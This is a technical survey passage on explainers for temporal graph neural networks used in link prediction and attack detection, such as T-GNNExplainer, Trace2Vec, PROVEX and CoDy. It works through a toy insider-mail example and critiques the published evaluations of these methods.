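A candidate event's score for a given target doesn't depend on which other events are still in the set, so the explorer needs only one score per candidate for the whole search.

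T-GNNExplainer combines masking and search. It gets a relevance model from perturbation, uses that model to choose which events to try removing, and checks the resulting sets with the real model during the tree search. For TGAT on Wikipedia, the same weights reached an AUFSC of −0.322 when PGExplainer only ranked events with them, but 0.842 when they guided the search.

Preparing the navigator takes time. *Self-Explainable Temporal Graph Networks based on Graph Information Bottleneck* (Seo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) points out that temporal graphs keep changing, so users regularly retrain the underlying model and then have to retrain the navigator too. The paper also calls MCTS highly inefficient.

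### The search on the outgoing mail

Suppose that training has given the five candidates in the mail example these relevance scores: 0.8 for the logon e1, 0.1 for the web browsing e2, 0.7 for the first opening of the file e3, 0.2 for the approval e4, and 0.6 for the second opening e5. The stopping size is two events, $\lambda$ is 1, and the reward is the detector's logit. (Factual fidelity would serve equally well, because it subtracts the same 3 from every reward and leaves the ranking unchanged.)

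The first rollout starts from the full set, with a logit of 3. The browsing event e2 has the lowest relevance, so the explorer removes it. It then removes the approval e4, which leaves {e1, e3, e5}. Now e5 has the lowest score, and removing it leaves {e1, e3}, which is the stopping size. The detector returns a logit of 4 for this set, and the explorer credits 4 to each of the three removals on the path.

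The selection rule divides by the number of times a removal has been tried, so it is undefined for an untried removal. A common solution is to try each new removal once before comparing it with the others. After the search tries each removal from {e1, e3, e5} once, the total number of trials is 3 and every bonus equals $\sqrt{3}/2$, or about 0.87.

| Event removed | Set left | Logit | Value under the rule |
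|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | e3, e5 | 2 | 2.87 |
| e3 | e1, e5 | 4 | 4.87 |
| e5 | e1, e3 | 4 | 4.87 |

From here on, the search alternates between removing e3 and removing e5. It ends with {e1, e3} or {e1, e5}, which have the same logit, higher than any other pair's. The two openings of the file are interchangeable to the detector, so the one the analyst sees depends on how the program breaks ties.

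The search eventually tries removing e1 again, because that removal's bonus grows while the search tries the other two. The second trial comes on the 25th visit to this set, or on the seventh with $\lambda = 5$. The right value of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If the explorer used probabilities instead of logits, the rewards would be 0.88 and 0.98, and the second trial would come on the sixth visit even with $\lambda = 1$. A setting that works for one detector may therefore make the search too narrow or too scattered for another.

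In this run, a plain ranking would have returned the same explanation, because e1 and e3 have the highest relevance scores. If the score of e1 were 0.5 instead of 0.8, a ranking would return e3 and e5, the two openings, with a logit of 2. The search would still remove e2 and e4 first, and then try removing e1, which earns a reward of 2. After trying the other two removals as well, it would find the pair with a logit of 4 and favor it over e3 and e5. The search can correct this error in the relevance model because it scores the sets themselves.

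### Stopping size and the cap on candidates

The stopping size determines what the search optimises, because rewards come only from the sets at the ends of the paths. Suppose the mail search had continued down to one event. From {e1, e3, e5}, removing e1 leaves the two openings, and either one alone gives a reward of 2. Removing e5 leaves e1 and e3. Removing e1 next gives a reward of 2, but removing e3 leaves only the logon, which gives 0. Removing e1 first now has the higher average reward, although it leads away from the best pair.

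This matters for fidelity curves, which need explanations of several sizes. Yuan and colleagues note that one can take subgraphs of other sizes from inside the tree. That saves time, but those subgraphs come from a search for a smaller explanation, which may have missed the best sets of the size needed, as the mail example shows. A separate search for each size would avoid this but take longer.

T-GNNExplainer also limits how many candidate events enter the root of the search tree. Hamar, Krastev and colleagues studied how two of the explainer's settings affect the trade-off between running time and fidelity, and their code includes experiments with caps of 5, 10, 20 and 25 candidate events. With a cap of 5, checking every subset would be simpler than searching, but with a cap of 25 there are 53,130 possible sets of five events.

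The search cannot select an event that the cap has excluded. If only the three most recent events in the mail example were candidates, the logon e1 could not be part of the explanation. Liu and colleagues raise this problem for attacks that unfold over months, where the explainer may discard the decisive events because they are old.

A program also has to either delete the events outside the cap from the history before the search or leave them in place. If it deletes them, the best pair from e3, e4 and e5 has a logit of 2. If it leaves them in place, as the code used by Sussek and Heindorf does, the logon and the browsing contribute to every score, and keeping e3 alone among the candidates gives a logit of 4. The explanation would then list only e3, although the detector's logit on e3 by itself is 2. Anyone comparing two explainers needs to know which method each one used, because the same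 list of events can get a different score under each method.

### What a search costs

The navigator saves time mostly by avoiding the need to run the model on every possible next set. Suppose an explainer starts with 25 candidate events, removes one at a time until five remain, and evaluates every possible removal at each step. It needs 25 runs for the first removal, 24 for the second, and so on down to 6, or 310 runs for one path. With 200 runs per score, as in SubgraphX, the total would be 62,000. The navigator replaces these with 25 relevance scores from a small network, and each rollout needs only one run of the real model, for the set at its end.

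A search with 500 rollouts therefore takes up to 500 runs of the model for one alert, while occlusion takes 26 for the same 25 candidates. The search may need fewer runs because different orders of removal can lead to the same set, and a program that stores the set's logit can reuse it. In the mail example, six orders lead to {e1, e3}. For a network with node memory, such as TGN, each new set can take a lot of computation because the explainer has to rebuild the memories from the events it keeps.

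Even if all 500 rollouts ended at different sets, they would cover less than 1% of the 53,130 possible explanations with five events, so the search may miss the best one. More rollouts help, but how much depends on whether the navigator directs them to the right part of the tree.

### When the relevance model is wrong

An action can remove an event but never put one back. If the navigator scores an important event too low, the explorer removes it near the root, and every set further down that branch lacks it. The search can recover only by returning to a set that still contains the event and removing a different one.

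Suppose the navigator had given the logon e1 a score of 0.05 instead of 0.8. The first rollout would remove e1, then e2, then e4, leaving the two openings of the file and a logit of 2. Assume that the explorer then tries each of the other removals at the root once. Whether it started by removing the browsing e2 or by removing e3, e4 or e5, the logon would be the least relevant event left, so it would be removed next. All five rollouts would therefore remove the logon within two steps, and none would find a logit above 2, although there are only ten pairs.

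The result also depends on how the program treats untried removals. If it counted their average reward as 0 instead of guaranteeing them a trial, the first six rollouts would all end at the same two openings, e3 and e5. The analyst would have little reason to suspect a problem, because those two alone do raise an alert. A reward of 2 means that the explanation is sufficient for the prediction, but a better set of the same size could still exist.

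Small errors near the end of a path are easier to repair than this. When e1 had a score of 0.5, it was still in the set after the explorer removed e2 and e4, and the explorer had to try only one more removal at the last step to find a better pair. With 25 candidates and a stopping size of five, an event has to stay in the set through 20 removals. If it has the lowest relevance score, the search removes it first whenever it expands a new set that contains it.

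Redundant events can produce such errors even if the navigator has learned its scores accurately. Suppose the employee opened the sensitive file ten times rather than twice, and one opening is still enough to add the full 4 to the logit. Under random masking with a keep probability of 1/2, an opening matters only in runs that hide the other nine, so each would score $4 \times (1/2)^9$, or about 0.008. Sampling noise could easily rank all ten below the web browsing. A search guided by those scores would remove one opening after another. Once nine were gone, the last would be essential to the alert, but its score would still be about 0.008 because the scores stay fixed during the search.

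A navigator trained like PGExplainer won't necessarily give such low scores, but its scores also stay fixed. Recomputing them at each new set would help but would require many more runs of the model. Raising $\lambda$ or the number of rollouts makes the search more likely to try neglected removals. The explorer could also choose some removals at random instead of always following the navigator's ranking.

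Hamar and colleagues tested the navigator's effect by replacing the trained network with a simple measure of similarity between the model's own embeddings. This lowered the AUFSC from 1.467 to 0.398 for TGN on Wikipedia but raised it from 0.444 to 0.596 for TGAT on one of the simulated datasets, so a trained navigator is not always better. *CoDy* (Qu, Gomm and Färber, 2024) uses a tree search to find counterfactual explanations, guided by rules instead of a trained navigator. The rules are based on an event's position in the graph, its age and its individual effect on the prediction.

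## What changes when the prediction is an attack alert?

T-GNNExplainer's relevance model learns from how the explained model's output changes when random parts of the history are given less weight. Liu and colleagues argue that this training suits link prediction but not attack detection. Their detection system, Trace2Vec, keeps T-GNNExplainer's tree search but replaces the relevance model.

### The argument about missing edges

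In link prediction, the negative case is a missing edge, but a malicious event is an edge that exists. Liu and colleagues say random masking relies on the assumption that nonexistent edges indicate an attack. Because this assumption is false, they conclude that masking can't measure how earlier events relate to an attack.

A low score from a link predictor means that an interaction was unexpected, and many unexpected interactions are harmless. An attack can also get a high score, for example when an employee who emails files to an outside address every week uses one of those emails to steal a file.

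The conclusion about masking doesn't follow, though. Masking hides candidate events, never the target event, and records the model's output. In the outgoing-mail example, hiding both openings of the sensitive file lowers the detector's logit from 3 to −1 while the mail stays in the record. No step treats a missing edge as an attack. The same procedure can explain the output of either a link predictor or a detector.

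So the objection is to explaining the wrong model, which can be fixed by training the model on attack labels. Liu and colleagues do this for one of their baselines, a version of TGN that they retrain to predict whether an edge is anomalous instead of whether it exists. Trace2Vec also still hides events, because its tree search scores each set of events by running the detector without the rest of the history. If a detector's output on a partial history were unrelated to attacks, those scores would be useless too.

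### The detector, the sniffer and the excavator

Attacks are rare, so Trace2Vec generates extra examples for training. It extracts small graphs of attack patterns from published threat reports and looks for similar subgraphs in the record of normal activity. It then alters those subgraphs by adding or removing nodes and edges, hiding features and taking random walks. The encoder first learns to tell the altered graphs from the normal ones. Liu and colleagues then fine-tune the encoder and a decoder on a small number of real attack events. The decoder returns the probability that an event belongs to an attack.

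This training suggests a better argument against random masking than the one about missing edges. Some of the manufactured attacks are normal graphs with pieces deleted, so a detector trained on them might raise its score whenever any events are missing. But that would also distort the rewards in the tree search, and Liu and colleagues do not test for this effect.

The relevance model, called the sniffer, takes two events, the alert $E_k$ and a candidate $E_j$, and returns one score $H_\theta(E_j, E_k)$. It represents each event by the features of its two nodes, the features of the event itself and an encoding of relative time. The sniffer reuses the detector's fine-tuned encoder and adds a small feed-forward network on top. The encoder was trained on attack samples, so the sniffer starts with some information about what malicious activity looks like.

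Liu and colleagues give neither a loss function nor training labels for the added layers, so it is unclear what the layers learn to predict and whether the sniffer's rankings are faithful to the detector. If the labels mark events from the same attack, the sniffer learns to recognise attack steps, including steps that did not affect the detector's output. Suppose the logon in the mail example was part of the theft but the detector gave logons no weight. A sniffer trained on these labels would still rank the logon highly, although removing it would leave the alert unchanged. If the labels instead come from the detector's responses to altered histories, the sniffer is closer to the masking it was meant to replace.

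The excavator runs the tree search with the sniffer instead of the navigator, and it starts from more events than T-GNNExplainer. For the hundredth event in a record, the root of its tree can hold all 99 earlier events if they meet certain conditions of place and time. T-GNNExplainer starts from the 25 closest events within two steps of the target (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026, *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow*). The larger pool gives the excavator more chances to lose an important event, because getting from 99 events down to ten takes 89 removals, compared with 15 from a pool of 25.

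### Results on CERT and ATLAS

Liu and colleagues tested Trace2Vec on two collections of logs, CERT and ATLAS. CERT simulates an organisation with 4,000 users over 516 days and records their logons, web visits, emails, file operations and use of external drives. A random sample of 41 users gave 1,306,644 events, of which only 470 are malicious. These come from five insider scenarios, each with a single culprit. ATLAS contains attacks that spread across several machines. They used two of these attacks, a phishing attack through the browser (M2) and a campaign against Microsoft Office (M5). Malicious behaviour is much more common in these logs, making up 13.7% of the data for M2 and 5.3% for M5.

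The baselines were GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and T-GNNExplainer. The table gives one split of the data for each attack set, and for CERT it is the split on which Trace2Vec had its highest fidelity. (Values above 1 show that these are not differences between probabilities.)

| Data and measure | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | T-GNNExplainer | Trace2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT, fidelity | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
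| CERT, AUFSC | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| ATLAS M2, fidelity | 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 1.79 |
| ATLAS M2, AUFSC | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.36 | 1.44 |
| ATLAS M5, fidelity | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.33 | 1.66 |
| ATLAS M5, AUFSC | 0.65 | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.45 |

Trace2Vec has the highest fidelity on every split, 9% to 21% higher than T-GNNExplainer's on CERT and 21% to 34% higher on ATLAS. On CERT, however, it scores slightly below the other three methods when an explanation may contain only a tenth of the candidate events, and scores above them from a fifth onwards. With 100 candidates, those limits allow ten and twenty events, and an analyst would usually prefer the shorter list.

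T-GNNExplainer's AUFSC on M2 is higher than its fidelity. The area under a curve between sparsity 0 and 1 can't exceed the curve's highest point, so either the fidelity figures are not the highest values on the curve or one of the two numbers is wrong. Liu and colleagues do not say at which sparsity they measured fidelity.

### Which change made the difference?

The two best methods both use tree search, so the gap between them can't show that search beats masking. The larger gap, from about 0.7 to 1.6, does separate search from masking methods, but GNNExplainer and PGExplainer were also designed for static graphs, and that may account for much of it. Between T-GNNExplainer and Trace2Vec, at least three things seem to change at once:

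| Component | T-GNNExplainer | Trace2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | apparently the retrained TGN, with one type of node | encoder for several node types, trained on manufactured attacks |
| Candidate events | nearby events, up to a limit | all earlier events that meet conditions of place and time |
| Relevance model | learned by random masking | built on the detector's encoder |
| Search | Monte Carlo tree search | Monte Carlo tree search |

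A gap in fidelity could come from the detector alone. Doubling every number in the mail detector's formula would leave its alerts unchanged, and the best two-event explanation would still be the logon and one opening of the file. But that explanation's factual fidelity would rise from 1 to 2. Fidelity scores from two detectors are therefore hard to compare unless their outputs have a common scale.

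m-krastev's repository shows how large such effects can be. With the same explainer and the same Wikipedia data, T-GNNExplainer's AUFSC is 0.842 when it explains TGAT and 1.467 when it explains TGN, a difference of 0.625. The largest AUFSC gap between Trace2Vec and T-GNNExplainer on any split is 0.32.

Changing only the relevance model can matter as much. When Hamar and colleagues swapped navigators, the AUFSC for TGAT on Wikipedia fell to 0.777 with a network that follows the published description more strictly, and to 0.469 with the similarity measure. Liu and colleagues include no such ablation, a test that changes one component and keeps the rest fixed. They attribute part of their gain to the sniffer, and they may be right, but testing this would require putting a navigator trained by random masking into Trace2Vec, with the same detector and candidates.

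### The insider who came back

Fidelity doesn't show whether an explanation contains the real steps of the attack. Liu and colleagues check for those steps in one case, that of employee CDE1846, who logs on to a coworker's machine, copies sensitive files and emails them out. The CERT data has 134 malicious events for this employee between 21 February and 25 April 2011. To test long gaps, Liu and colleagues added ordinary email and web activity until the record ran from 1 January to 1 June.

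The case is a sequence of steps from $t_1$ to $t_{54}$. The employee logs on to the colleague's machine at $t_8$, opens sensitive files from $t_9$ to $t_{19}$ and logs out at $t_{20}$. Ordinary browsing follows until $t_{33}$. At $t_{34}$ the employee returns to the colleague's machine, copies files and sends them to an unknown address. In explaining the alert at $t_{53}$, Trace2Vec recovered the first visit, while T-GNNExplainer left out everything from $t_8$ to $t_{20}$.

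Liu and colleagues say T-GNNExplainer missed the first visit because of its limit on the number of neighbours, and counting supports them. If each step is one event and the limit is 25, the oldest candidate for $t_{53}$ is $t_{28}$. No relevance model could have recovered the first visit from that pool, whether or not it was trained by random masking. The case is good evidence for keeping old events among the candidates, but no evidence for the argument about missing edges.

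Liu and colleagues also report that T-GNNExplainer failed to identify $t_8$ and $t_9$ as anomalous. A post-hoc explainer doesn't raise alerts, so the failure was presumably the detector's, which suggests that the two explainers were applied to different detectors. If T-GNNExplainer's detector didn't use the first visit, the explainer was faithful in leaving it out. An analyst reconstructing the theft would still want to see that visit, but its omission would then be the detector's fault.

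Researchers can run a larger test against known attack events by building the attacks themselves. Xiong and colleagues generated random social networks and planted groups of attackers in some of them. Each group's attack was a house-shaped pattern of six interactions within seven time steps. Their network learned to identify whether a graph contained such a group with 99% accuracy. They then measured each explainer's precision, the share of its selected events that belonged to an attack. T-GNNExplainer reached 0.237, and a version that also hides events from node memory reached 0.265. Occlusion, which hides one event at a time, reached 0.714. Their own method, which traces contributions backwards through the network and its memory updates, reached 0.874.

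Occlusion did about as well as that method when a graph contained one group of attackers, but often failed when there were several. Hiding an event from one group doesn't cancel the alert if another group can trigger it alone, just as hiding one opening of the file has no effect in the mail example. In a separate experiment with simulated infections, Xiong and colleagues gave T-GNNExplainer different starting candidates and it still did poorly, so the limit on candidates is probably not its only weakness.

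### Explaining surprise in system logs

Another way around the missing-edge problem is to train on normal activity alone. *Kairos* (Cheng, Lv and colleagues, 2023) does this, so it needs no attack labels or invented edges. It works on provenance graphs, which record how processes, files and network connections on a computer interact. Kairos processes these interactions in order, keeps a state for each node and predicts the type of each new event, such as a read, a write or an execution. The lower the probability it gives to the event's actual type, the higher the event's anomaly score.

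Kairos raises an alert for a group of linked time windows rather than a single event. It collects suspicious nodes in each window, links windows that share such nodes, and alerts when the combined score of the linked windows is too high. It then draws a summary graph of the suspected attack. In one simulated attack that began with a flaw in the Firefox browser, the summary reduced 32.4 million edges to 29. The analyst can see what happened but not which events contributed most to the score.

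*PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) added that second part without tree search. For each 15-minute window in an alert, it picks up to 25 events with the highest anomaly scores and applies GraphMask, which learns which edges it can drop while keeping the anomaly score close to the original. It also selects up to 20 suspicious nodes and runs GNNExplainer and a third explainer on their events. The third explainer learns a range of plausible values for each edge's importance instead of a single number, because Dhanuka and Rastogi had noticed that small changes in the starting point could lead to different explanations. The final report leaves out this measure of uncertainty.

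The PROVEX evaluation covers one attack on one host, from a security exercise run by the US research agency DARPA. GraphMask gave its highest weight, 0.85, to the edge recording a web server starting a command shell. The analyst gets a ranked list of such edges for the window, followed by details for each suspicious process or file. An explanation takes a few seconds per event, but took about 30 seconds in one case that had to run without a graphics card.

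The most useful test was to remove individual edges and rerun the detector. Without the edge from the web server to the shell, the anomaly score fell by 78% and the alert disappeared. Removing a file the shell had written lowered the score by 52%, and removing the shell's outside connection lowered it by 41%. Each of these removals also cancelled the alert. Removing two edges with low GraphMask weights changed the score by only 3% and 1%. The three large effects add up to 171%, so they must overlap and can't be read as shares of a total.

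However, the removed edges were probably suspicious events themselves. Deleting one removes its own anomaly score from the window's total, so the total falls even if that edge had no influence on how Kairos scored the other events. The test supports GraphMask's ranking of which events belong in the alert, but it is weaker evidence about which earlier events made a later one look suspicious.

The other two explainers have a more basic problem. Dhanuka and Rastogi set both to find edges that help the model predict the event's actual type, but an event is anomalous because the model gives that type a low probability. Based on their formulas, these explainers should favour edges that make the event look normal, which is close to the opposite of explaining an alert. GraphMask avoids this because its objective is to preserve the high anomaly score.

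This also makes the headline figures for GNNExplainer hard to interpret. Dhanuka and Rastogi report that removing its explanation lowers "model probability" by 0.82 and that keeping only the explanation lowers it by 0.15. Their threshold for a suspicious event is an anomaly score of 5.016. If that score is the usual cross-entropy, $-\log p$, the model gives a suspicious event's actual type a probability below 1%, which can't fall by 0.82. In that case, the figures must refer to some other probability or include ordinary events. They also don't compare the explanations with randomly chosen edges, and they acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the explanations help analysts.

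When Kairos raised a false alarm over rare but harmless maintenance activity, the explanation correctly identified the unusual edges behind the score. An analyst could use this to dismiss the alert, but might also take a neat explanation as confirmation of an attack.

### Structure and time in snapshots

Two papers from August 2026 explain anomaly detectors that work on graph snapshots. Both use a dataset of messages between 1,899 students. It contains no known attacks, so the researchers inserted artificial edges as anomalies. This has the same problem that Liu and colleagues raised. An edge inserted at random is unusual because its two nodes had no reason to interact, and no earlier steps led to it. These tests can show whether an explainer tracks the detector's computation, but not whether it can reconstruct an attack.

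In the first paper, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution*, explain AddGraph, which combines the connections in the current snapshot, an attention-weighted summary of the last two snapshots, and a recurrent memory of older ones. Their explainer gives the analyst one answer for each part: the most influential neighbours, the more suspicious of the two recent snapshots, and the older snapshot that mattered most. The middle answer comes straight from the attention weights. The other two use gradients, which measure how fast the score $f$ changes when an input changes slightly:

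$$\phi_{uv} = \left| A_{uv}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial A_{uv}} \right|, \qquad g_k = \left\| \frac{\partial f}{\partial H^{t-\omega-k}} \right\|$$

Here $A_{uv}$ is the weight of the connection between nodes $u$ and $v$, $H$ is the detector's memory at an earlier snapshot, and $\omega = 2$ is the length of the recent window. The first formula is zero for any pair without a connection, so it can't show that two nodes had never been in contact, which may be the main reason for flagging an artificial edge.

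For an edge that scored 0.954, the explainer named both endpoints and one other node, and pointed to the last snapshot before the recent window. Each snapshot in this experiment holds 5,300 messages, so the analyst learns roughly when to look but still has a lot to read.

To test the third answer, Nekka and colleagues compared the effect of changing the chosen older snapshot with the effect of changing a random one. They used ten edges from each of four groups: confident correct alerts, borderline correct alerts, false alarms and random edges. The average effect was 0.127 for the chosen snapshot and 0.074 for a random one. For the confident correct alerts alone, the effects were 0.332 and 0.125. If the overall averages weight the four groups equally, the other three groups average about 0.059 and 0.057, so nearly all of the advantage comes from alerts the detector was already sure about.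 Analysts need more help with borderline alerts and false alarms, where the method seems to do little better than choosing a snapshot at random.

The structural test was even less informative. Keeping the top five neighbours reproduced the score almost perfectly, but a node had only 1.75 connections per snapshot on average, so the top five often included every neighbour. A plain gradient method gave identical results. A full explanation took 10.1 seconds, compared with 1.65 seconds for the plain gradient.

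That is slow for a long list of alerts. In the second paper, Nekka, Seba and colleagues (2026), in *Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors*, train one network to explain every alert in a single pass, much as PGExplainer does. The detector, StrGNN, looks at the connections around a target edge in each of five snapshots and passes the results through a recurrent network. The explainer assigns one weight to each connection and another to each snapshot. Its training minimises

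$$\mathcal{L} = \ell(m) + \lambda_s\,[\kappa - \ell(1-m)]_+ + \lambda_\tau\,[\kappa - \ell(g)]_+ + \mathcal{R}$$

where $\ell$ is the detector's loss on its own original prediction, so a low value means that the prediction survives. The first term rewards a mask $m$ that preserves the prediction. The second penalises the explainer if the prediction also survives on the connections that the mask leaves out, and the third does so if it survives after the most important snapshot is switched off through $g$. The remainder $\mathcal{R}$ keeps the explanation small and tidy.

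The method takes 0.66 milliseconds per alert, or about a second for all 1,653 edges in the test. Nekka and colleagues compared it with three alternatives, allowing each to select 20% of the connections. Temporal fidelity is the effect of removing the chosen snapshot divided by the effect of removing a random one. Stability measures how closely the ranking of connections stays the same after a tiny change to the input, with 1 meaning no change in order.

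| Method | Drop when explanation is removed | Temporal fidelity | Stability | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.228 | 0.973 | 0.002 | 0.00 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 1.842 | 0.405 | 1.79 |
| Separate mask for each alert | 0.337 | 0.836 | 0.538 | 177.97 |
| Single-pass explainer | 0.317 | 1.601 | 0.913 | 0.66 |

The simple gradient finds the important snapshot more reliably than the trained explainer, and it would need only about three seconds for the full list. Speed is therefore a strong reason to choose the trained explainer over fitting a separate mask for each alert. It is only a weak reason to choose it over gradients, because the trained explainer's main advantage there is stability.

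Unlike Liu and colleagues, Nekka and colleagues ran an ablation. Training with only the requirement to preserve the prediction gave a temporal fidelity of 1.081, barely above chance, compared with 1.601 for the full objective. The comparison rests on only three training runs, but it keeps the detector fixed and shows that the explainer has to learn about time explicitly. Nekka and colleagues also found that the published StrGNN code mixed up its time axis, so a step in the recurrent network did not correspond to a snapshot. Without their correction, an explanation could have included a date that had nothing to do with the score.

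Stability has a weakness as a measure, because an explainer that ignored the detector and always returned the same ranking would be perfectly stable. Nekka and colleagues checked for this by replacing the trained detector's weights with random ones. The rankings from before and after still had a correlation of 0.27, which they attribute to patterns the explainer learned in its own training. If so, some of what an analyst sees comes from the explainer rather than the detector.

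## How does a search find events whose removal would cancel the prediction?

T-GNNExplainer, like TempME, looks for events that preserve a prediction when the rest of the history is removed. In the outgoing-mail example, such a search returns the logon e1 and one opening of the sensitive file, e3. Removing these two doesn't cancel the alert. The other opening, e5, is still in the history, so the logit only falls from 3 to 1. Cancelling the alert requires removing both e3 and e5, which lowers the logit to −1.

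A factual search doesn't need to return that pair, because the second opening adds nothing to the first. A counterfactual explanation must include every event that could replace the ones removed. If the employee had opened the file ten times, a factual explanation would still need only one opening, but a counterfactual one would need all ten.

When a model has only two labels, cancelling an alert is the same as getting the label "ordinary." Yu and Ha (2026), in *From Explanations to Interventions*, point out that the two goals differ when a model chooses among many outcomes, such as which page a user will edit next. Removing events may then cancel the original prediction without producing the desired alternative.

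### Removing the most influential event first

Qu and colleagues built GreeDy as a simple method for finding counterfactual explanations. It tries removing single events, keeps the removal that pushes the logit furthest towards the opposite label, and repeats this with the remaining events. It stops when the label changes or when no further removal pushes the logit in that direction. In one example, three removals take the logit from 2.854 to 1.996, then 0.816, and then −0.052, which changes the label.

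On the outgoing mail, GreeDy gets stuck:

| Event removed | Logit in round 1 | Logit in round 2, without e1 |
|---|---|---|
| e1, logon | 1 | |
| e2, browsing | 3 | 1 |
| e3, first opening | 3 | 1 |
| e4, approval | 4 | 2 |
| e5, second opening | 3 | 1 |

In round 1, only removing e1, the logon, lowers the logit, so GreeDy removes it. In round 2, no further removal lowers the logit below 1, and the search ends. GreeDy returns {e1}, the best set it found, although the detector still gives the mail a 0.73 probability of being malicious.

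Allowing removals that leave the logit unchanged would help a little. GreeDy could then remove e3 and then e5, bringing the logit down to −3. But the explanation would be {e1, e3, e5}, and the logon doesn't belong in it, because removing the two openings cancels the alert even if the logon stays. A final step that puts events back one at a time would drop the logon from the explanation.

On real histories, GreeDy doesn't try every removal. Qu and colleagues gave it up to 64 candidate events and let it test ten per round. If it tested only the three most recent events in the mail example, e3, e4 and e5, removing any one of them would not lower the logit, so it would return an empty set.

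### CoDy's tree of removals

CoDy, the main method of Qu and colleagues, uses Monte Carlo tree search so it can return to removals that looked useless at first. The root of its tree is the full history, and each step down removes one more event. A counterfactual explanation with two events is therefore two steps from the root, whereas T-GNNExplainer reaches its factual sets only after many removals. CoDy also runs the model on every set it reaches, because any of them could give a counterfactual explanation.

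For an alert, CoDy scores a set of removed events $R$ by how far the logit has moved towards 0:

$$\text{score}(R) = \max\left(0,\; \frac{f(H) - f(H \setminus R)}{|f(H)|}\right)$$

A score above 1 means that the logit has crossed 0 and the label has changed. As the search continues, CoDy averages each set's score with the scores of the sets below it in the tree. To decide where to go next, it starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

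$$\alpha \cdot \text{score} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{exploration}$$

where the exploration term is larger for sets with few trials. Qu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2/3. They say this emphasises exploration, but by the formula it gives twice as much weight to the score.

Some of the sets in the mail example have these initial scores:

| Events removed | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| e1 | 1 | 0.67 |
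| e3 | 3 | 0 |
| e1, e3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| e3, e5 | −1 | 1.33 |
| e1, e3, e5 | −3 | 2.00 |

CoDy favours the branch that starts with e1, for the same reason GreeDy does, and may well find {e1, e3, e5} there first. As it searches that branch, the exploration term for the other branches grows, so CoDy eventually removes e3 and e5 while keeping the logon.

Many sets have equal scores or no score yet, so CoDy also needs an order in which to try them. Qu and colleagues compared four selection policies. The random policy shuffles the events, and the temporal policy starts with the most recent. The spatio-temporal policy starts with the events closest to the target in the graph and uses recency to break ties. The event-impact policy uses occlusion and starts with the event whose removal alone changes the prediction most.

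Recency happens to be a good guide for the mail because e5 is the last event before it. Event impact is a poor guide because occlusion ranks the two openings the same as the web browsing.

### When CoDy stops and what it returns

When CoDy finds a counterfactual explanation, it stops adding events to that set, since this could only make the explanation longer. It keeps searching the rest of the tree until it has explored all of it or used up its iterations. It then returns the smallest set it found whose removal changes the label. If several are equally small, it picks the one that changes the logit most.

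Qu and colleagues suggest that a practical version could save time by stopping at the first success. In the mail example, the search might then return {e1, e3, e5}, which would falsely suggest to the analyst that the logon also had to be removed. They also suggest running GreeDy first and, only if it fails, starting CoDy with GreeDy's results already in its search tree.

If CoDy finds no set of events whose removal changes the label, it falls back on the set whose removal moved the logit furthest toward changing it. The analyst needs to know when an explanation is a fallback rather than a counterfactual, because removing the fallback's events would not have prevented the alert.

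When CoDy succeeds, it has run the model without the events and confirmed that the label changes, but the set may not be the smallest that changes it. Yu and Ha explain that their own search returns the fewest changes among the options it has examined, and that a failure means only that it found nothing within its budget. The same holds for CoDy. With 64 candidates there are 2,016 pairs, so if CoDy spent 64 of its 300 iterations on single events, the rest could cover at most 12% of the pairs. CoDy would be sure to find the smallest set only with unlimited iterations, and only among sets drawn from the 64 candidates.

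### How often CoDy succeeds

Qu and colleagues tested CoDy on link prediction with TGN and TGAT, using datasets of messages between students (59,835 events), students' forum posts (33,720 events) and Wikipedia edits (157,474 events). They reported results for correct and incorrect predictions separately because the explanations for each may differ.

The main score, AUFSC+, is an AUFSC computed from the flip rate, the share of targets for which removing the explanation changes the label. It therefore can't exceed 1, and it doesn't grow when a model produces larger logits, as an area based on logits would. The table gives the results for TGN.

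| Method and policy | Messages, correct | Forums, correct | Wikipedia, correct | Messages, incorrect | Forums, incorrect | Wikipedia, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-GNNExplainer | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| GreeDy, random | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| GreeDy, spatio-temporal | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| CoDy, random | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
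| CoDy, spatio-temporal | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| CoDy, event-impact | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

T-GNNExplainer is a factual explainer, so its low scores are expected. In the mail example, removing the events it selects leaves the alert in place. GreeDy is a more useful comparison for CoDy. When both use the spatio-temporal policy, CoDy's AUFSC+ is 16% higher on average. Most of that gain comes from Wikipedia and from incorrect predictions about forum posts. The two methods score almost the same on correct predictions about messages and forum posts.

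CoDy also needs far more computation than GreeDy. With this policy, it ran the model 262 times per explanation on average, compared with 37 for GreeDy. Running the model takes up about 98% of CoDy's time, so its speed depends almost entirely on the model it explains.

The choice of policy matters much more for GreeDy than for CoDy. Compared with random order, the temporal, event-impact and spatio-temporal policies raised GreeDy's AUFSC+ by 386%, 304% and 485%, respectively, and CoDy's by 14.3%, 29.6% and 36.7%. GreeDy tests only ten candidates per round and can't backtrack, so it can't recover from a bad order as CoDy can. But GreeDy with a good order scores higher on average than CoDy with a random one, with about a seventh of the computation. Here, knowing that nearby, recent events tend to matter helps at least as much as the tree search.

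CoDy does best with the spatio-temporal policy on correct predictions and with the event-impact policy on incorrect ones, though the differences are small. A user usually doesn't know whether a prediction is correct, so Qu and colleagues recommend the spatio-temporal policy.

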